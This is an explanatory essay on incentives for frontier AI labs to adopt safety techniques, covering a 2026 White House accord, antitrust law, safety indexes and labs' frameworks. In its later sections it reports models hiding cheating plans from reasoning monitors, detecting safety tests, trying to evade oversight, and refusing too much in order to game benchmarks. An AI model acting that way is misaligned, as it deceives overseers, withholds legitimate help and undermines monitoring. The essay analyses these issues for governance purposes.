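On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of checks:

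1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

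Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. Each company remains free to choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could reduce the danger by making labs spend more on safety, but the labs would cancel part of that benefit by speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change this. Gan adds that the model can't measure how well the audits would work.

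That verdict matters less for a safety technique that doesn't slow a lab down. The bigger obstacle to adoption is that the companies didn't agree to use any particular technique. They also didn't agree on one auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. An auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company could pass with modest controls that work, even if it ignored a better technique that a rival had published.

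The signatories present the accord's checks as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology, according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the signing that companies earn trust through safety. If customers reward companies that pass an audit, n rises and labs will adopt some techniques they would otherwise refuse. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so customers may have no way to tell which companies are careful.

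The accord's provisions for outside audits and regular meetings are a stronger argument for it than trust. An auditor with access to a lab's training records could detect a broken pledge to adopt a technique, and regular meetings could turn one lab's method into a standard for all of them. The accord sets up these arrangements before anyone has agreed on what to enforce, which may be why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of later laws. A law that named specific safeguards and set a penalty larger than the gain from refusing would be the kind of common rule that solves the basic game.

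### Competition law

Agreements among competitors can break antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or raise prices. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of frontier AI, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs consider the exchange an unlawful agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, but don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

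If the complaint succeeded, each lab could still act on its own, which the models predict it won't do, but labs couldn't make the agreement that would make acting worthwhile. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was concerned that the two together would protect established companies from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and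 Google on safety for several weeks without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern.

Under antitrust law, agreements among labs on release dates or the pace of development are riskier than sharing safety information, because they affect what companies sell and when. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing technical safety information to sharing information about cyberattacks, which the two antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems. Defensive techniques, incident reports and model weaknesses are similar to what that statement covered. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

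On this reasoning, labs can publish safety techniques and copy those of rivals with little legal risk. An agreement that requires every lab to use a technique, and penalises any that doesn't, is harder to classify. If the technique blocks attacks without changing ordinary answers, the agreement resembles a shared defence. If it delays releases or makes models less useful, a customer could argue that the labs had agreed to sell a worse product. Agreements are therefore most exposed to lawsuits when they cover techniques that lower scores, which are also the techniques that most need an agreement.

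Legal uncertainty can discourage labs from cooperating even when cooperation is lawful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing and the pooling of resources even when these are clearly beneficial. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would only partly reduce that fear, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

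For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber gave no count, so they show the range of expert opinion better than they show how common each view is.

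One expert thought that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. A third doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, because the Supreme Court may have ruled this out in a case about professional engineers. One of those who rejected an exemption wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own. Direct regulation would also spare labs the legal risk of agreeing among themselves to adopt a technique, because each would be obeying the law.

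## What happens when safety itself is ranked

In the worked examples so far, the ranking has measured only capability. A ranking that also counted safety could change a lab's decision. Suppose a website combines two scores into one:

total = (1 − w) × capability + w × safety,

where w is the weight on safety, between 0 and 1. A technique that adds a points of safety and removes t points of capability changes the total by wa − (1 − w)t, so the total rises if

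w > t / (a + t).

If the technique adds 120 points of safety and causes the same 30-point loss as in the basic game, the threshold is 30/150, or 0.2. A lab that already uses a similar method might gain only 20 points of safety, so its threshold would be 30/50, or 0.6. If w is 0.3, the first lab's total rises by 15 points and the second lab's falls by 15. In the basic game, 15 points are worth about $20 million. The ranking therefore gives the less careful lab a reason to adopt the technique, but still penalises the more careful lab for adopting it.

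A ranking that gives safety a 20% weight could be strict or lenient, depending on its scales. If the website doubled its safety scale, the same technique would add 240 points and the threshold would drop to 0.11.

Buyers may also ignore the combined score and look only at capability. Suppose a share q of the ranking reward follows the combined score and the rest follows capability, and that a point is worth the same in both. The condition becomes

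q × w > t / (a + t).

With w at 0.3 and q at one half, the effective weight is 0.15. The first lab gains 15 points in one ranking and loses 30 in the other, so it needs some private benefit to justify adopting. For rank alone to favour adoption, at least two-thirds of the reward would have to depend on the combined score.

Nobody seems to have measured q for AI models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six labs and 51 groups of customers. Its benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than customers do, and late in a run they give safety less weight than customers do. A simulated lab that chases scores therefore invests in a different mix of abilities from the one customers need. But Dave and colleagues set the customers' needs by hand, so the shortfall in safety is an assumption and isn't evidence about real demand.

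### The AI Safety Index

The best-known safety ranking of labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It covers six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Reviewers grade the areas they know and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades in each area, then averages the six area grades.

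A new training technique can raise a lab's grade only slightly under this method. Better results on safety benchmarks count mainly toward the current harms grade, which also covers privacy, past incidents and military work. If a technique raised that grade from C to B, the lab's overall score would rise by about 0.17 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

The table compares the July 2026 scores with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

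| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 |

Only Meta improved, and the average score of the eight companies graded in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Small changes, such as the 0.03 drop that took OpenAI from a C+ to a C, mean little because the institute added two indicators and changed the panel between editions. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is harder to attribute to those revisions.

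Meta has improved considerably since the first edition in 2024, when it failed and Anthropic led with a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Its latest gains came in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. But its grade fell from D+ to D− in current harms, the area closest to how its products behave. The new indicators on incidents and military use may explain some of that fall. Still, Meta seems more likely to have improved its procedures and paperwork than to have made its models safer.

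Reviewers criticised Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause, but they also judged its safety framework the most detailed of the nine, and its grade for the framework rose from C+ to B− in the same edition. A framework's detail can evidently outweigh a weaker pledge in the grading.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a second index, grades what companies disclose. It scores them on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the energy used in training or the results of its risk tests. A company can earn points for revealing a poor result.

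The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some also set up internal processes for preparing the reports. This is the clearest documented response to either index, but it was a change in what companies disclosed. Several gained points by stating that they used no human labour to create training data, which they could do without changing their practices.

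The fall in 2025 is partly due to a new set of indicators and first-time participants, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published figures for the computing and energy behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, an index mainly motivates labs near the bottom, and a lab already in the middle would be willing to sacrifice very little capability for a higher score.

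### Better disclosure or safer models?

The institute sends each company a survey, and answering it is one of the AI Safety Index's indicators. In December 2025, five companies took part for the first time, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency. In 2026, the five companies that answered ranked above the four that didn't. Careful labs may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. xAI had answered before but didn't in 2026, which may explain some of its fall.

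Whistleblowing policies show how hard it is to tell whether an index caused a change. In 2025, only OpenAI had published its full policy, and it did so after press reports about its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI安全指数*, a copy of the summer 2025 edition. By July 2026, Anthropic had published one too. The index rewards publication, but OpenAI was responding to the press, and the record doesn't show why Anthropic followed. New laws may also prompt such changes. The institute notes that five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

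Documents are also easier to improve than models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and suggests specific improvements for each. A company could follow many of those suggestions by rewriting the document, so a higher score wouldn't show that it had adopted any new safeguards. The rewriting may still be worthwhile, since a published promise gives outsiders something to check.

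Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring adoption. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker launched in December that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models did worst. But a good result doesn't show which technique produced it, or whether the lab copied that technique or invented it.

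### Restaurants, hospitals and cars

Other industries have had public safety grades for decades, so researchers have been able to measure what the grades changed.

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) measured the cards' effect by comparing cities within the county that made them compulsory at different times. It found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. The paper also compared the county with the rest of California and found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

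The finding that the cards reduced illness has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the cards were introduced. Hospital admissions then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Customers may well have responded to the cards, but the evidence that they prevented illness is weak.

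Hospital report cards had a more troubling effect on how hospitals recorded their patients' illnesses. From the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In New York, Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45% in three years. But hospitals supplied the information used in the adjustment. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, which lowered the adjusted death rate for the same number of deaths.

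Surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. When Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania's heart specialists, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards. It included all heart-attack patients, even those who never had surgery, so a hospital could not improve the result by choosing whom to treat. In the two states, bypass patients' hospital spending before surgery fell by roughly 4% to 5%, a sign that they were healthier. Heart-attack patients as a whole had worse outcomes and higher costs, and the sickest did worst.

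If a test counts only harmful answers, a lab can improve its score by making its model refuse more questions, even when a doctor or security researcher has a good reason to ask. Surgeons can similarly improve their results by refusing difficult patients. A test can correct for this by also counting the people turned away, as Dranove and colleagues did with patients.

Scale AI's *Fortress* does part of this. It pairs each of its more than 1,000 malicious prompts with a similar but harmless one, and publishes one score for harmful answers and another for needless refusals. But it ranks models only by the first score and shows the second in brackets. A model that refused everything would rank at the top, though its score in brackets would show that it also refused the harmless prompts.

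Crash tests have the best record of the three. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests cars in the United States, found that drivers in frontal crashes are 46% less likely to die if their car has the institute's top rating in an older frontal test rather than its lowest. Some of that difference may come from careful drivers buying better-rated cars.

Carmakers also improved what the institute tested more than what it didn't. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one earned the top rating again. The institute responded by rating passenger protection too.

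The nearest equivalent for labs is training a model only on the kinds of attack that a benchmark contains. This still improves safety somewhat, just as a stronger driver's side does. The crash-test institute could widen its test because it buys the cars and crashes them itself. Evaluators of AI models can likewise widen their tests of any model on sale, but they depend on labs for information about training methods and unreleased models.

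### When a safety score measures the wrong thing

A safety test can reward little further improvement once the leading models have nearly perfect scores. Suppose a lab has only five safety points left to gain, and a technique lowers its capability score by 30 points. Adopting the technique raises the lab's overall score only if safety has a weight above 30/35, or about 0.86. The lab gets almost no credit even if the technique prevents serious harm that the test doesn't measure. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index said that passing its benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality", and several noted that strong scores coexist with serious harm. The Future of Life Institute replies that benchmarks should be read as a minimum standard and that it plans to cover more kinds of harm.

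Some supposed safety tests mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score across dozens of language models. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A lab can therefore rise in a ranking based on such a test just by building a more capable model. A technique that made a model safer but less capable might even lower its score. In the threshold formula, *a* would then be zero or negative, and no weight on safety would make the technique worth adopting.

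Some of the most capable labs also rank at the top of the AI Safety Index, but that doesn't show that the index has the same fault. The institute chooses companies partly by their rank on Arena, and the largest labs have more staff to run tests and publish policies. Mistral and DeepSeek scored poorly on both the benchmarks and governance.

In December 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*. A high score may therefore overstate how safely a model acts for customers, even if the lab did not intend this. A safety score raised this way could give customers nothing, whereas the methods labs use to raise capability scores at least give them a model that answers benchmark questions well.

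### Graders who need the labs

An evaluator that sells its services to labs has a reason to keep them happy. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered payment to outside testers, which limited the testers' independence, and that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. In its 2026 survey, the institute therefore asked companies about their financial and governance ties to each tester.

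*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large field experiment in Gujarat, India, which suggests that such ties matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Dave and colleagues report that AI evaluators have proposed their own conditions on access to models, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

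Graders can also depend on labs for future jobs. Klyman, who helped lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed the move and said they had finalized all the scores beforehand. Klyman took no further part, and another team member reviewed Klyman's earlier work. These steps address the obvious risk, but a grader who hopes to work at a lab may have a motive to be lenient long before any job offer.

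The AI Safety Index depends on labs for information. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are true. A company can also look worse because it discloses less, even if its practices are sound.

The institute's own views could also bias the grades. It campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. A company could reject that call and still have good safeguards. The institute responds that the graders are independent experts with no conflicts of interest. It keeps their individual grades confidential, which protects them from pressure but also hides how much they disagreed.

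Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing open-weight models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It has a point on some indicators, because a developer cannot stop users from removing safeguards from a model on their own computers. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral has not done. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the institute had contacted Mistral many times without getting an answer to its survey.

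OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to their grades in December 2025 with statements that described their investments in safety but promised no changes (Los Angeles Times, *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity*, 2025). Tegmark told the newspaper that labs lack incentives to put safety first because the industry is unregulated. Customers could provide some incentive by choosing models based on these grades. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. That is sound advice, and it gives buyers little reason to pay more for a model from a C+ lab than for one from a C lab.

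## What labs have adopted from one another

Labs have adopted at least five safety methods or practices that a rival used or proposed first, and have held back from others. Each delay in the table runs from the originator's first use or publication to the date a rival made its own version public. Rivals may have used a method earlier without announcing it, so the real delays could be shorter.

| Method | Originator | Rivals and delay | Likely effect on score | Rival's stated reason |
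|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017; OpenAI's commercial models, January 2022 | Anthropic, 3 months after January 2022; DeepMind, 8; Meta, 18 | Raises it | Anthropic wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless |
| AI feedback based on written principles | Anthropic, December 2022 | Google, 12 months | About zero | Google wanted fewer harmful answers |
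| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, 3 months; Google DeepMind, 8; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, 17 | None, unless a lab delays a release | Microsoft and Amazon cited a pledge they had made to governments |
| Watermarks in text | Google, May 2024 | OpenAI had built one but not released it by August 2024 | About zero | OpenAI cited evasion and stigma for some users |
| Leaving written reasoning unpenalised | OpenAI, March 2025 | Google, 19 months | About zero, with a possible loss later | Google found that a penalty made shortcuts harder to see |
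| Filters against help with weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, 2 months | Slight loss from extra refusals | OpenAI called them a precaution for a model that might be dangerous in biology |

Training on human feedback is the easiest case to explain. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A lab would adopt a technique with that effect just to improve its ranking. Anthropic didn't need to copy the method from a rival because its co-founder Dario Amodei had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced it, while he was working at OpenAI.

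Anthropic's AI feedback method replaces some of the work of human raters by having a model criticise, revise and compare answers according to a written list of principles. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models described a procedure loosely inspired by this method, with Google's own content policies as the principles. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a lab crediting a rival's safety technique. Google reported that its overall procedure dealt with most of the harmful text it had identified, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

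A text watermark slightly changes how a model picks its words, so software with a secret key can later recognise the pattern. Google tested one on about 20 million Gemini answers and found users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. OpenAI had built its own version but was still withholding it when The Wall Street Journal reported on the project in August 2024. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival's product didn't.

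This is close to the hockey players' problem, because much of the feared loss comes from adopting watermarking when rivals don't. A leaderboard would not show that loss, since the answers are just as good, so a technique can leave a lab's ranking unchanged and still drive away customers. OpenAI publicly gave different reasons, saying that people could remove the watermark by translating or rewording the text, and that detection might stigmatise people who write in English as a second language. The survey also recorded what users expected to do, which may not be what they would have done.

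OpenAI added its filters two months after Anthropic did, but the labs may have reached similar solutions independently because they faced the same danger. Each added its filters when it released a model and could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's system also used a quick first check that passed suspicious conversations to a stronger model, about six months before Anthropic published its own two-stage design.

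### Leaving a model's reasoning unpenalised

When a reasoning model plans to cheat on a task, it often writes the plan down first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and final answers. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that when it penalised such plans during training in an experiment, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. It advised other developers not to put strong pressure on a model's reasoning.

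Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations jointly argued for protecting this kind of monitoring. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), called it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The practice therefore spread partly through cooperation between researchers at rival labs, which the basic game leaves out.

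Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, later described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the model had improved. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

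So far the practice has taken little effort, because a lab only has to leave the model's reasoning alone. Models learn from human writing and tend to reason in language that people can follow, as Google DeepMind's alignment researchers note in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026). But other training can make this reasoning harder to read. For example, a reward for brevity may push a model towards abbreviations that people can't understand. The researchers have therefore developed a way to predict when a lab can train on reasoning without making it much less readable, and they are preparing for the possibility that monitoring stops working.

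If unreadable reasoning made models more capable, a lab that kept its model's reasoning readable would lose points to a rival that didn't. The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 was about this possibility. The Next Web (2026) described reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the company might have deliberately limited how much of Astra's reasoning people could see to improve the model's performance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". When Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI calls this problem an open research priority.

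Pachocki's worry shows how a false report that one lab has abandoned the practice could lead a rival to abandon it too. Outsiders can't check such a report because they don't see how either lab rewards its models during training. Google's account of its own mistake is useful partly because no one outside the company could have discovered it.

### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first from a major lab, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections needed at each. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as explained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), a research nonprofit in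 London.

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had such a framework, including xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

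The dates suggest that labs published safety frameworks largely because governments asked them to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first framework in the week before Seoul and its second in the week before Paris. Amazon published on the day the Paris summit opened. Without Anthropic's example, governments might have had no model for what to ask for. But that example alone had not led Meta, Microsoft or Amazon to publish frameworks in the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the Seoul pledge.

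Anthropic wanted other labs to introduce policies similar to its own and hoped these would become voluntary standards or inform laws, according to a company statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company concluded that only part of this had worked out. GovAI credits the frameworks with providing a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A lab can thus influence a slow rival by giving lawmakers a working example, even if the rival would never have copied it voluntarily.

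A race to the top may improve the labs that join it but leave out the ones that matter most. If the danger comes from the least careful developer, as in Polborn's model, good frameworks at twelve labs do little to offset the lack of one at another. Mistral had still not published a framework in July 2026. Seventeen months is also a long time in this industry, especially for a practice that begins with writing a document.

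### Copies in name and in substance

In most of these documents, the lab names a few severe threats, sets a threshold for each and lists what it will do if a model crosses it. The documents differ in how dangerous a model must be before the lab acts.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that model. Suppose a Meta model and a rival's public model could both guide someone through making a biological weapon. Read literally, Meta's definition would not put its model over the threshold, because the person could use the rival's instead. If the rival used the same definition, neither model would count as critical.

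Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticises another part of the definition, which requires a model to have all the capabilities needed to carry out the threat. A model that helps with a single important step may therefore escape the stricter safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies its thresholds in practice. Meta did adopt the practice of publishing a framework, but its threshold is so high that the framework may rarely require Meta to do anything.

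The commitment to pause fared worse than the thresholds. Several labs adopted some version of it, but the Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 four of the largest had weakened or voided theirs. Anthropic, whose commitment started the trend, was among the four, so a lab that copied its policy in 2026 would have copied a different commitment from the original.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

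Many frameworks allow a lab to consider its rivals' safeguards when it sets its own. Williams and colleagues found explicit or implicit provisions for this at six of the thirteen organisations in October 2025.

| Lab | How a rival's model could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then admit the overall risk and urge the US government to act. |
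| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, subject to four conditions. |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | It treats a model as critical only if the threat could not occur without that model. |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. |
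| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and tools, which might include rivals' models. |

Explicit clauses permitting labs to relax their safeguards spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy had mentioned only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but the company adopted a much broader clause in October 2024. Google DeepMind introduced one in February 2025, and OpenAI did in April 2025. The dates show that permission to relax safeguards can spread at least as fast as the safeguards, though they don't prove that either lab copied Anthropic.

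In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still said some measures would have limited social value unless the whole field used them.

The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk, the danger that one model adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a lab's expensive safeguards may prevent very little harm. Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards can also put a lab at a competitive disadvantage, although none of the frameworks gives this as a reason.

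Game theory offers another defence of clauses that let a lab weaken its safeguards if a rival does. In the repeated version of the basic game, both labs keep using a technique because each expects that if it refuses, the other will drop the technique too. A published clause could serve as that threat. But it can deter only a lab that prefers everyone to be careful and expects others to notice if it isn't. If a lab would have weak safeguards whatever its rivals did, the clause would not change its behaviour and would only permit the others to weaken theirs.

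OpenAI tried to limit this danger. When it announced its April 2025 framework, it said that before making an adjustment it would rigorously confirm that the landscape had changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

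To illustrate the last condition with invented ratings, suppose that two labs with such clauses have safeguards rated 8 and 7 out of 10, and a third lab releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 3. The condition would let the first two labs drop to just above 3. If the third lab then dropped to 1, they could drop again to just above 1. They would always have to remain more careful than the third lab, but its safeguards would set the limit on how far theirs could fall, unless they judged the overall risk too high.

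### How matching a rival can raise total risk

To conclude that relaxing its safeguards would do no harm, a lab has to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and lacks equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues doubt that labs can establish either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder because public test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and the rival may have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

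Competitive pressure biases labs toward concluding that their rivals are careless. That conclusion lets a lab save money or win back points, so the lab has a motive to accept weak evidence for it.

Even a correct comparison may not be enough. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same:

- Criminals must know about the less protected model.
- They must be able to switch to it easily.
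- They must gain nothing from using both models together.

The third is unlikely to hold, because one model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing its code, so two unprotected models can be more useful than either alone. The first can fail too, since a criminal may only know the most famous product.

Accidents are a simpler problem, because more users mean more harm. Suppose a small lab has 10 million users, and its chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. A large lab with 200 million users has better safeguards and harms one in a million each year, or 200 people. If the large lab relaxed its safeguards to the small lab's level, it could truthfully say that its product was no more dangerous than its rival's, but it would harm 2,000 people a year, raising the total from 300 to 2,100.

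The same objection applies to losing control of a model. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second such model with a separate 1% chance almost doubles the total risk. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Small changes can also add up. Each lab may be right that its own adjustment makes little difference, but nobody is responsible for their combined effect. The labs' reasoning would seem strange in other industries. As Williams and colleagues remark, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

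Relaxing a safeguard may also expose a lab to legal liability. A lab that introduces a safeguard has acknowledged the risk, so it would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. Some courts have also held several asbestos companies liable for one worker's illness, although no company could have prevented it alone. If judges treated AI labs the same way, a rival's carelessness would be a poor defence, and relaxing a safeguard would lower the private benefit, n, instead of raising it.

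### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab citing competitors when it weakened a commitment. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

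The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened. It gave up the pledge because it expected that keeping it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

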